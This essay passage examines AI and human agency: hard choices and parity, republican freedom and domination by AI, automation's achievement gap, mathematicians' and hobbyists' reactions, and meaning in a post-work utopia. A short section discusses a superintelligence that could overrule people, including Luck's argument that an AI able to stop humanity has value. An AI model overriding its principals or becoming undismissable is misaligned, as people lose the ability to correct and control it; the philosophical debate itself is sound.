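Some decisions may have no best answer for the agent to find. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone choosing between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting more financial security, and she cannot say that either job is better overall. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $500 a year would make the accounting job better. But even with the extra money she cannot say that accounting is better, so the jobs are not equally good either.

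Chang (2017) calls options like these "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies do not favour either of them. A person can then commit herself to something that one of them offers, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy or the financial security of law, and this commitment gives her a new reason to choose that option. She can also drift, perhaps by taking the safest path or the one her parents would like. Chang also thinks that people partly shape who they are through their responses to hard choices, which can include choices about hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens. If that is right, many more choices could express the chooser than Scanlon's examples suggest.

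Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues from Chang's theory that AI cannot make hard choices for people and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Suppose u is the number that a system gives each job. Since neither job is better, the system would have to give them the same number:

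u(music) = u(accounting).

But the system would also give the accounting job a higher number if it paid $500 more:

u(accounting + $500) > u(accounting) = u(music).

The better-paid accounting job would then beat music, which the person denies. No set of single numbers fits her judgements.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that AI cannot recognise a hard choice. A system could use several rankings and call one job better only if they all agreed, which would leave these two jobs unranked. Also, the single number used in training a language model measures how well the model performs, not how good Ruth's jobs would be, so the model can still tell her that neither job is better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly objects that Chang does not say whether the theory is about language models that give advice or algorithms that make choices directly.

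Goodman argues more convincingly that a person's preferences may not be settled until she chooses. The copying agent might correctly predict, as an old friend might, that Ruth would commit to music. But on Chang's view, she does not have more reason to choose music until she commits to it, so the agent would be acting on a reason she had not yet created. The improving agent would have no better option to find before she committed.

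Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that robots, unlike people, cannot create reasons by committing themselves. Kozlovski accepts that an algorithm that picked one of the two jobs would be easy to write, but thinks that people would harm their own agency by using it. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, compares the result to becoming the person one's parents want, with AI in place of the parents. Chang proposes that AI recognise hard choices and leave them to people.

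Not everyone accepts that parity exists. John Broome explains similar cases by saying that "better than" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that one job is better. On his view, the agent would still have no best answer to find, but Ruth might have less reason to object if it tossed a coin. Chang rules out tossing a coin between options on a par, because an arbitrary choice ignores a real difference between them.

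The more serious difficulty is that people can commit themselves after somebody else has chosen. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's example of someone for whom Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, and who makes Harry the best of the three by committing to him. But couples in arranged marriages also commit themselves to each other. Chang describes commitment as something a person does internally, which nobody else needs to recognise, so Ruth could presumably let the agent accept a job and then commit herself to the work.

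Ruth would still lose something, because her commitment would no longer determine which job she got. That loss seems real when she is choosing a career, but almost nonexistent when she is choosing a toaster. Chang also regards drifting as a rational response to a hard choice, so under this theory Ruth has a reason to want the chance to commit, but does not have to take it every time.

### Living at another's mercy

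Pettit is concerned with what others could do to a person, even if they never do it. Prospect's *Book review* describes his example of Nora, from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing, but he has great power over her, and Pettit thinks she is therefore not free. This is the republican idea of freedom, which comes from ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explains it with the Roman image of a slave who has a kindly master.

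In Pettit's account, someone dominates a person's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. They can interfere by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An agent that hid a cheap flight from Ruth would remove an option, and one that lied about the cancellation terms would misrepresent one. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others and moving house. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of the other's power to interfere.

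A perfect record does not remove this worry. The agent may have done what Ruth wanted for ten years, but if it could have done otherwise at will and she could not have stopped it, she had her way only with its permission. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the argument to AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow writes that "The pets of kind owners are still pets", and argues that people can be free while another agent has power over them only if they can effectively contest its decisions.

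But the agent in the thought experiment always chooses well, which could mean that it cannot choose badly. It would then lack the power that Pettit objects to. Sparrow accepts that people might keep their freedom if an AI could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and worries that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. Ruth has a more ordinary problem, because even if her agent cannot choose badly, its maker might be able to replace it with one that can.

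The company also fits Pettit's account better than the software does. Pettit holds that a dominator must know about its power, because someone who does not know they could interfere is not really able to. Whether Ruth's agent knows anything in this sense is debatable, but its maker presumably knows that it can change the agent. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that AI already threatens republican freedom through digital advertising and social media algorithms.

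In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) disputes Sparrow's premise that people should want to be free from all domination. Sparrow's argument would apply equally to a perfectly good God, whom people also could not overthrow, yet many people want such a God to exist. Luck then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI that can overrule people stops them, and this seems better than having an AI that cannot. Luck adds that parents need some power over their children to care for them. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them for the right reasons.

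The alien example supports stopping people from doing terrible things to others, but not overruling Ruth about her own savings. Luck does not claim that adults need the same supervision as children. Republicans accept laws that stop people from harming one another, but they want the people living under those laws to control whoever enforces them. Luck's reply works best if everyone knows that the AI is good, and Luck is not confident that a real one would be.

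Pettit's argument gives Ruth a reason to want an agent she can dismiss, but not a reason to make her own decisions. If she can dismiss the agent tonight and run her affairs without it tomorrow, she can let it decide a great deal without being at its mercy. She has reason to worry about an agent she cannot dismiss, even if it leaves most decisions to her.

### Whether choosing the delegate is enough

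Ruth has already chosen to use the agent. People often choose a doctor, an architect or a trustee and leave the details to them, without feeling they have lost control of their lives. Deci and Ryan would count Ruth's delegation as autonomous if she delegated willingly. Her choice also removes the insult Walker describes, since nobody has denied her the opportunity to choose.

Choosing a delegate can also express something about the person who chooses. If a couple pick an architect because they love her houses, the house she builds them reflects some of their own taste. But if Ruth picks an excellent agent to write her speech for her sister's wedding, her choice shows good judgement about agents and very little about what she thinks of her sister. For the same reason, if she picks an agent before she knows that she will have to choose between music and accounting, she does not commit herself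 to either.

How much Ruth hands over, and for how long, also matters. Raz's part author can leave many decisions to others, but someone who at thirty hands over every later decision has made only one large choice about the rest of her life. If she cannot take those decisions back, she is also at the agent's mercy, even though she agreed to this. Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom could not require that he be free to give up his freedom. Ruth's arrangement is far less serious than slavery, but Mill's argument explains why agreeing to it once may not be enough.

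People who say that choosing the delegate is enough also have to explain why Ruth should make that choice. If she should leave decisions to the agent because it makes them better, she should also let a perfect agent decide whether she needs an agent and which one to use. Anyone who thinks she should make this choice herself, even if she would choose less well, accepts that a choice can be worth making for reasons other than its results. They must then explain why those reasons never apply to choosing her job or her sister's present.

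## Whether automation takes achievement out of work

People often want credit for a result as well as a say in it, and for many adults work is the best chance to earn that credit. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation can take away that chance even when people keep their jobs. They call this loss an achievement gap, which occurs when a workplace produces something good but no worker can claim it as an achievement. It is the reverse of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

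### Four conditions for an achievement

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it, the effort and sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Each is a matter of degree, and someone can do badly on one and still have achieved something.

A more valuable result makes a greater achievement, though a result of neutral value, such as winning a board game, can also count. The person must have caused the result without relying mostly on luck, so nobody achieves wealth by buying a winning lottery ticket. An achievement must also demand something of the person, such as effort, time, attention or stress. A professional runner may suffer less in a marathon than a beginner, but has given up years to training. These demands can't be arbitrary, so people earn no extra praise by making a job harder than it has to be. An achievement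 doesn't have to be voluntary, since someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still run it.

Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to weaken the first three conditions. Machines take over the most valuable tasks and separate the worker from the result. They also save effort, which is usually why the employer bought them. Danaher and Nyholm give little weight to the effect on voluntariness, because many people already have little choice about their work.

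Danaher and Nyholm draw on the philosopher Susan Wolf to argue that losing achievement makes work less meaningful. Wolf thinks a life is meaningful if a person cares about what they do and it is worth caring about. For a job to meet this standard, the workplace must produce something valuable, the worker's own tasks must be valuable, and the worker must see that they are. But people also find meaning in their colleagues, their skills and their autonomy, so an employer could in principle make up for lost achievement. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that this would always work, because good colleagues do little to make up for a job reduced to stapling papers together, and a highly automated workplace may have fewer colleagues.

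### One worker before and after

Suppose Owen plans a town's bus timetable, which takes him ten weeks every spring. Over twelve years he has learned that the hospital's night shift ends at a quarter past seven and that the college bus has to wait for the late train. Then the council buys an AI agent that can write timetables.

Danaher and Nyholm describe three ways people work alongside machines. Owen could direct the agent, telling it that nobody leaving the night shift should wait more than ten minutes. He could maintain it, correcting faulty passenger counts and restarting it when it fails. Or he could follow it, putting up new signs at the stops where the agent tells him to.

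| | Before the agent | Owen directs it | Owen maintains it | Owen follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of what he produces** | A timetable | The aims of a timetable | Clean data | New signs |
| **His part in the timetable** | He chose nearly every departure | He chose what it should achieve | Indirect | None |
| **Cost to him** | Ten weeks, after years of learning | A few days, after years of learning | Routine hours | Tiring but needs little thought |
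| **Voluntariness** | He chose to be a planner | Much the same | He stays for the salary | He stays for the salary |

Owen keeps most of his achievement if he directs the agent, but perhaps not all. Danaher and Nyholm point out that the people who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not choose its moves and were surprised by them. If the agent finds a clever way to link two routes and Owen can't explain why it works, he has a weak claim to the idea.

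This view of achievement may be too individualistic, as Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge. Owen wrote the timetable and others drove the buses, but all of them could take some credit for getting people in the town to work. If Owen maintained the agent, he could still take pride in the service, provided that the buses would run badly without him. Taking pride in it would be harder if anyone could do his new job after an afternoon's training.

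### Achievements that automation adds

Owen's case shows that one worker can lose an achievement to automation, but it does not show that there will be fewer achievements overall. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) accepts that individual workers can lose achievements but argues that Danaher and Nyholm have not established an overall decline, because they leave out two ways in which automation can add achievements.

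Scripter uses the term "achievement spread" for cases where a machine takes over one part of a job and lets less skilled people do better at the job's main purpose. For example, a country doctor might get software that recognises skin cancer as well as a leading specialist does. The specialist's diagnostic skill becomes less exceptional, but the country doctor now saves patients she would have lost, and treating them is still difficult. Scripter expects achievement spread when the automated task is only a means to something more important, the rest of the job remains challenging, and people aren't competing for the result. The example meets the last condition because one doctor curing her patients doesn't stop another from curing his.

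In an achievement swap, a machine frees people to achieve something else. An economist told Scripter that statistical work thirty or forty years ago involved many laborious calculations. Software took these over, and economists moved to designing statistical models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable. Cash machines similarly left bank tellers more time to advise customers. Owen might use his ten free weeks to plan the town's first night bus.

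These examples show that automation can remove drudgery and improve a job, but not how often it does. The economist is one person who stayed in the profession and liked how it changed. Tellers who disliked giving financial advice might describe the change differently. Outsiders can also easily misjudge which tasks are drudgery. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the reasons people give for building robots, cites research on craft workers who developed their skill through routine work, and recommends asking workers which tasks they would be glad to lose.

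Scripter also thinks that some supposed achievement gaps are really losses of autonomy. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of an Amazon warehouse worker who collects items along a route planned by an algorithm. Scripter replies that choosing the route was never much of an achievement and that the work is still physically hard. But the worker has lost control over where to go and how fast, because the scanner that gives directions also lets managers track each person's pace. An employer who mistook this for a lack of achievement might award prizes to the fastest worker, which would leave the scanner's directions and tracking in place.

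The distinction also applies to Owen. He may achieve less than before if he directs the agent, but he still decides how the buses should serve the town. If he follows the agent instead, he loses both the achievement and the decision, and giving him a prize for putting up signs would not restore either.

### When the machine can do the whole job

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". That would be an achievement swap on a large scale. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to work out what a client wants. But the swap depends on what the remaining 10 per cent of the job is.

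Scripter tests the reply with an imaginary technology that lets anybody cure any illness by touch. The patients would be delighted, but Scripter concedes that the healers might have no achievement left, because healing would no longer be difficult. Scripter answers that AI will not make medicine like this in the near or middle term. The reply fails wherever this forecast is wrong. For example, if the agent can plan the night bus as well as the day buses, Owen can't escape the problem by moving to the night bus.

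Even then, people would still do some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a furniture factory where machines build the tables and people carve a design of their own into each one. Buyers might pay more for the carving because it is human work, however well a machine could carve. Residents might similarly want Owen himself to explain why their bus no longer stops outside the church, but a town needs only a limited amount of this work.

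Owen could also keep writing the timetable by hand. He would seem to meet all four conditions, since the timetable would be useful, he would have written it, it would have taken him ten weeks, and nobody would have made him do it. But if the agent can produce an equally good timetable in a minute, his ten weeks of work seem to break the rule against arbitrary costs.

The same objection doesn't apply to a woman who climbs a mountain that has a cable car, because she wanted to climb it and not just to be at the top. Difficulty is part of the point of mountaineering, but the townspeople want buses and don't care how hard the timetable was to write. When people pay for work because of its results, a machine that can do the whole job takes away most of the reason for a person to do it the hard way. If Owen's timetable were worse than the agent's, passengers would also have to wait longer for their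 buses so that he could have his achievement.

### A job that a machine could do

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, July 2026) models how a machine could make a job less meaningful even if nobody ever used it.

The model assumes that, besides their pay, workers value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. If a machine could credibly do the job, the work is just as useful, but the result depends less on the worker.

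Some invented figures show what follows. Suppose Owen could earn €50,000 in a job he feels nothing about. Planning a useful timetable is worth €4,000 a year to him, and knowing that the town depends on him for it is worth another €8,000. The lowest salary he would accept is

50,000 − 4,000 − 8,000 = €38,000.

A company has an agent that would cost it €42,000 a year to run. The council has no reason to pay that much when Owen will do the job for €38,000. The company then shows at a public demonstration that its agent can write a timetable just as good as his. Owen's work is as useful as ever, but knowing that the town depends on him is now worth only €1,000 to him. The lowest salary he would accept becomes

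50,000 − 4,000 − 1,000 = €45,000.

After the demonstration, the company can sell the council its agent for, say, €44,000, although neither the agent nor Owen has become better at planning timetables. The company and the council both gain from the sale, but it leaves people €4,000 worse off overall, because the agent costs €42,000 to run, while keeping Owen in the job really cost only €38,000 once his satisfaction is counted.

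Salaries may not rise to cover the whole loss. If an old contract already paid Owen €40,000, which was €2,000 more than he needed to stay, he would bear €2,000 of the loss himself, and the council would have to make up the rest to keep him. Gans also distinguishes a machine's quality from its publicity. Better quality improves what the machine produces, whereas publicity only makes the human job less attractive.

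The model depends on whether people mind being replaceable. Most workers already are. A nurse knows that another nurse could take her shift, and she may find the work meaningful anyway. One answer to this objection is that the other nurse would have to leave her own patients to do it, so each nurse still adds something to the world. Software can be copied easily, so it could take over the work without being withdrawn from other patients. Another answer is that people may not think much about being replaceable until somebody demonstrates a replacement, which is why publicity matters in the model.

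Lee Sedol's retirement fits Gans's argument. He gave up professional Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo by four games to one, though no machine had taken his place in human tournaments. According to Danaher and Nyholm, he told reporters that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one player. But a champion cares about being the best, and most people have never been the best at their jobs, so they may not react to automation as he did.

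*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers, gives some idea of how many people could be affected. A third of the workers said they got a sense of purpose, learning or social contribution from their work, and 17 per cent valued it for recognition and prestige. Neither pay nor occupation clearly predicted who valued work for reasons other than money. But these answers don't distinguish the satisfaction of being useful from that of making a difference, and only the second declines in Gans's model.

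### Whether AI can do the tasks that people enjoy

An achievement swap improves a job only if the machine takes the worse tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is likely to take those tasks. They had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from their own fields on 33 questions, such as whether the task leaves them free to decide how to do it. Each task got ratings from at least three people who knew it well. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 10,131 tasks in the same way, and used an index based on patents to estimate which ones AI could do or greatly speed up.

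The tasks AI could do scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom than those it couldn't, which involved more contact with other people, such as noticing how somebody feels or building a relationship. So the prediction that AI will take the dull work and leave people the creative work may be wrong.

The differences were small, though. Ranjit and colleagues reported any reliable difference of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings of individual tasks differed from human ratings by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than human ratings differed from each other. Errors like these can cancel out over thousands of tasks, but not if the model consistently overrates the creativity of the kind of work that AI can do. When the researchers used only the human ratings, six of their seven main differences held up, all except the one for creativity. The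 results for happiness and freedom are therefore more secure. But they still concern what AI could do, and a worker whose favourite task gets faster might enjoy doing more of it.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that this is a recent change. In a 2013 estimate, the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying and meaningful ones. That was no longer true in a 2023 estimate that took account of language models. The two estimates used different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

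Many people expect work to get worse. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed adults across the United States for *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*. Of those with jobs, 70 per cent said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Among all adults, 62 per cent expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling, and 65 per cent agreed that people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. The last question assumed that AI would make work less meaningful, so the answers don't show that this is happening.

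Among people who had recently used a language model, 30 per cent thought AI would make it easier for workers to live meaningful lives over the next five years, 30 per cent thought it would make it harder, and 33 per cent thought it would do both equally. Half of the workers were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, but only 40 per cent were as confident that they would control their own career path.

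An earlier and larger survey found workers more hopeful. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, and more of them saw potential benefits than potential harms from robots and AI for their safety, comfort, pay and autonomy at work. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' opinion of automation, but the prospect of more say in how their employer used it made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the view that workers mainly want control, though perhaps they doubted that anyone would listen to them.

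Both surveys record expectations. Better evidence would come from following people like Owen for several years as their jobs changed.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Research mathematicians are among the first people to have seen AI do the most admired part of their work. Gans (2026) reports in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that in September 2026 AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded with an open letter expressing their worry. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results.

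*I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." He had cried at night and woken his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University described "enormous grief" in the same article but felt exhilarated on some days. Kevin Buzzard wrote in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) that he was extremely excited about the future of mathematics, though many colleagues seemed upset. A month earlier, Anthropic had beaten him to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

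Duminil-Copin still has his medal and his past theorems, but he loses those he might have proved next. Mathematics is also a hard case for Scripter's reply, which works best when people aren't competing for the result. A country doctor can cure a patient whatever the specialists have done, but nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. The mathematicians' grief doesn't confirm the prediction of Gans's model that a demonstration alone would be enough to cause it, because the machines had actually done the work.

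Roman Sauer had a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another, and had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. "I am stunned," he wrote. By Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, his old achievement may have grown, because it led to more valuable results than he knew. The new proofs are not his achievement, though, since he did nothing to produce them.

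Some mathematicians would say that proving theorems was never the real achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If so, people could make an achievement swap, leaving the proofs to AI and concentrating on understanding them. But Bessis's own experience makes the swap look harder. He once announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide, without publishing a proof, and hoped a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. Hundreds of machine proofs could have the same effect unless mathematicians start giving more credit for explaining a result than for reaching it first. AI may also learn to explain its proofs well, and then the swap would have the same problem as Owen's night bus.

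The mathematician Ben Green opened a meeting at the Royal Society by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* Both could be true, since a period of great progress in proving theorems may not be good for the people who used to prove them. These are early reactions from people who chose to speak, and some of them may feel differently in a few years.

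### The closing of decomp.dev

Decomp.dev is a website for people who reconstruct the source code of old video games as a hobby. They work backwards from the finished program. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. A professional programmer told Read Only Memo that the work had a steep learning curve but that somebody in the community always had the right answer. The website showed what percentage of each game the volunteers had finished.

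In October 2026 the site's founder, Luke Street, announced that it was closing. By then AI could do much of the work. Street explained that watching the percentage rise had been motivating when every fraction of it "took real human effort", but that with AI it had become "a hollow numbers game" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The percentage still measured how much of the game was finished, but not how much effort people had put in, which is what the cost condition in Danaher and Nyholm's account concerns.

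Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people who lose achievement at work might find it in hobbies instead, though they warn that automation could take it out of hobbies too. This happened to volunteers on decomp.dev. In Gans's model, an employer can pay people more when their work means less to them, but nobody pays these volunteers, so they can only put up with the loss or stop.

However, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Street accepted that people could use AI well and objected mainly to what some of them had done with it. They copied other people's unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, or rushed out barely working versions of a game while the volunteers were still reconstructing it. Many had no idea how the code worked, although learning this was one of the main reasons for the hobby. According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect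 of decompilation has been broken*, some went ahead against the wishes of the people who had started the projects.

The volunteers had therefore lost some control as well as some achievement. They had made their code public, so they could never veto what strangers did with it. But until AI made the work easier, few strangers could finish a project without joining the group, so the people who had started it could largely decide how it was done.

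Automation also helped some hobbyists. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how a man named Chris had used an AI coding agent to speed up his reconstruction of the game *Snowboard Kids 2*, and included the chart of Chris's progress from decomp.dev. Chris chose to use the agent on his own project, whereas strangers used one on the projects of the volunteers Street was defending.

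## Whether a life without necessary work can be meaningful

The volunteers on decomp.dev were unpaid, but AI still took away much of their reason to carry on. If machines come to do everything better than people, they could also take away much of the reason for most activities that people turn to after losing a job. If Owen no longer plans the buses, he can still cook for his family, help his daughter with her maths and grow vegetables. But if a machine did all of these better, and his daughter preferred talking to it when she was upset, his family would not need him for anything either.

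The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that people have safely built AI far more capable than themselves and use it well. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do practically all paid jobs. Under deep redundancy, even the effort people make for their own benefit has almost no practical use. Owen would not need to go running, because tiny robots could get him into shape while he slept. He would not need to study Italian either, because AI could edit the language into his brain.

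Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as a relatively superficial problem. A society could teach people to use their leisure well, through sport, art, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to deal with because it threatens many of these replacements for work too.

### What only a particular person can do

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. He is optimistic that people could live well without these necessities. They could enjoy intense pleasure, contemplate beauty, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a club.

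Some purposes would not be artificial. If one person wants another to do something personally, a machine cannot do it instead. The interviewer gives the example of a wedding speech. If Ruth's sister wants to hear what Ruth has to say, only Ruth can give her that. Bostrom thinks some traditions work the same way, because a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not really be continuing them.

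Deep redundancy therefore depends on what people want from one another as well as on what machines can do, so Bostrom's answer could fail if those wants changed. He accepts that AI companions might become better company than many friends, and if Ruth's sister came to prefer the agent's jokes, Ruth's speech would lose its purpose. People also can't easily create such needs deliberately. Bostrom suggests that someone could give a friend a purpose by adopting a wish that the friend do a certain thing, though he admits that the simplest version is "a bit hokey". If a neighbour decided that she could not be happy until Owen learned the cello, for example, learning it would mostly be a chore for him.

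Hammerton adds that, according to Thaddeus Metz's influential theory of meaning, people in Bostrom's utopia would lack something important because they could no longer produce anything of value. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and that this might be enough. But he doesn't defend this view against its rivals in any detail, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Hammerton thinks readers need that explanation to judge whether the added pleasure would be worth losing some meaning.

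### Games

John Danaher, who helped develop the idea of the achievement gap, is more enthusiastic about a life without work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that people should withdraw from paid work into a life of games, family and friends, if a basic income or something similar supports them. He thinks work tends to put people under others' power and take over their free time, even if some people enjoy it. But machines that could free everyone from bad jobs would probably also replace people in science and charity, so he proposes games, which do not have to be useful.

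Danaher borrows his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In a game, players willingly accept rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching their goal. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose and the players know this. Making a table by hand becomes a game in this sense when machines make tables more efficiently and nobody makes them by hand for money.

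Owen could compete with other planners to plan buses for an imaginary town. Unlike writing the real timetable by hand, this would keep no passengers waiting, and the difficulty would be part of the reason to compete. Winning could therefore count as an achievement under Danaher and Nyholm's four conditions. Danaher also thinks people can practise a craft better without economic pressure, and Owen would no longer have to cut good routes to save money.

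Chess gives some support to this view. Machines have played better than any human for decades, but people still enjoy human tournaments, which exclude machines. On decomp.dev, the volunteers had no such protection, because they were producing something other people wanted, and nobody had to follow the volunteers' rules to produce it.

The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther accept that automation threatens achievement but reject Danaher's remedy. They think an activity gives life meaning only if it aims at something objectively valuable, such as helping people, discovering truths or creating beauty. Players who know that their game is trivial cannot sensibly use it to pursue any of these aims. Knell and Rüther describe a "striving gap", in which people lose the opportunity to try for a valuable result as well as to achieve it. Owen could not reasonably set out to improve the town's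 buses if he knew that the agent would always do it better.

They illustrate the objection with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill forever. Suppose the rock rolls down a million times and then stays at the top. Sisyphus now has a goal and an artificial obstacle, but his life hardly seems more meaningful. The example is a little unfair to Danaher, because Sisyphus has not willingly accepted the rules, as a player must, and pushing a rock gives him little chance to develop a skill. Still, Owen used to get nurses home after the night shift, and winning a game set in an imaginary town would not get them home.

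Danaher can reply that even a trivial game may involve friendship and real skill, which are not trivial. People can also need one another within an activity that nobody outside it needs. The world could do without Ruth's choir, but if one of its two altos is ill, the choir needs the other. Games may therefore preserve more of what people value in work than the word "trivial" suggests, though they do not preserve the chance to relieve serious suffering.

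Knell and Rüther would keep that chance by expanding work in care and teaching and dividing it so that everyone could do a little. They would also count understanding science and art as a source of meaning, even for people who create neither. Their plan for care assumes that machines cannot adequately replace carers because they lack consciousness and empathy, so it is an answer to shallow redundancy. If patients came to prefer machines, only the appreciation of science and art would remain of their proposals.

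### Doing things and having them happen

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) bears on whether appreciation and pleasure would be enough. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone could feel that she was writing a great novel while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse, partly because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

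Bostrom warns against dismissing pleasure too quickly, since people who look down on a life of bliss might change their minds if they tried it. But, as with the job in Toronto, being glad afterwards would not show that they had been wrong to refuse. Refusals are not conclusive either. Some people may reject the machine because they are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, 46 per cent said in one version that they would stay.

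An AI agent that plans real buses differs from an experience machine because the passengers really get home. Owen's situation is much closer to Nozick's "result machine", which would bring about in the world any result its user would have brought about. Nozick thought people would still object to this machine, because it would be living their lives for them.

That objection applies to some activities much better than to others. Owen might want to teach his daughter to ride a bicycle himself, but if she were ill he would not care who had discovered the cure. Lederman (2026) argues in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that discoveries matter for what they bring about. Alexander Fleming saved many lives with penicillin, and his life would be no worse if an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier. However, the alien did not save Fleming's patients, whereas a machine that had already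 cured them would have left him with nobody to save. So even if people need not worry about machines making discoveries first, they might still worry about losing the chance to help others.

Lederman accepts that helping people who need help is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a real loss, but denies that the loss would make the world worse overall. Lederman thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because one could no longer be a hero. This seems right about disease but is less persuasive about Owen teaching his daughter to ride, because she does not have to suffer for him to teach her.

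### What a superintelligence should leave undone

If people want to do some things themselves, a helpful superintelligence would need to hold back from some of what it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, discussed this in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what he calls fun theory. In *High Challenge* (2008), he imagines people who no longer have to work and play computer games instead. The games are difficult, so they get a program to help with the hard parts. One programmer is now undoing the difficulty that another added, and if the program removed all the effort, there would be no game left to play.

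Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, explains how help can take away control even if it appears small. Suppose an AI wants Owen to end up with at least $1,000,000. It correctly predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. Owen seems to have earned nearly all of the money. But if the AI had predicted that he would earn nothing, it would have given him the whole million. If E is the amount he earns, up to a million, his total is

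E + (1,000,000 − E) = $1,000,000.

His earnings cancel out, so working harder makes no difference to what he ends up with. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does, and his total becomes

1,000,000 + E.

If he still earns $999,750, he ends up with $1,999,750. The second AI has given him both far more money and more effective control, because he is now a dollar richer for every dollar he earns.

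One might object that Owen still has to work to avoid poverty after the first AI has paid him $250 and left. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently good predictor would have foreseen his idleness and paid him more. Owen's choices would make more difference if the predictor were less accurate. He could also believe they made more difference than they did, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this false belief would be enough: "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do".

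Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they have learned to build aircraft that fly instead of praying for gravity to spare them. A superintelligence might likewise make broken bones heal in a day instead of catching every child who falls out of a tree. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines it fading into the background and eventually vanishing when people no longer need it, though he would not program this personal preference directly into an AI.

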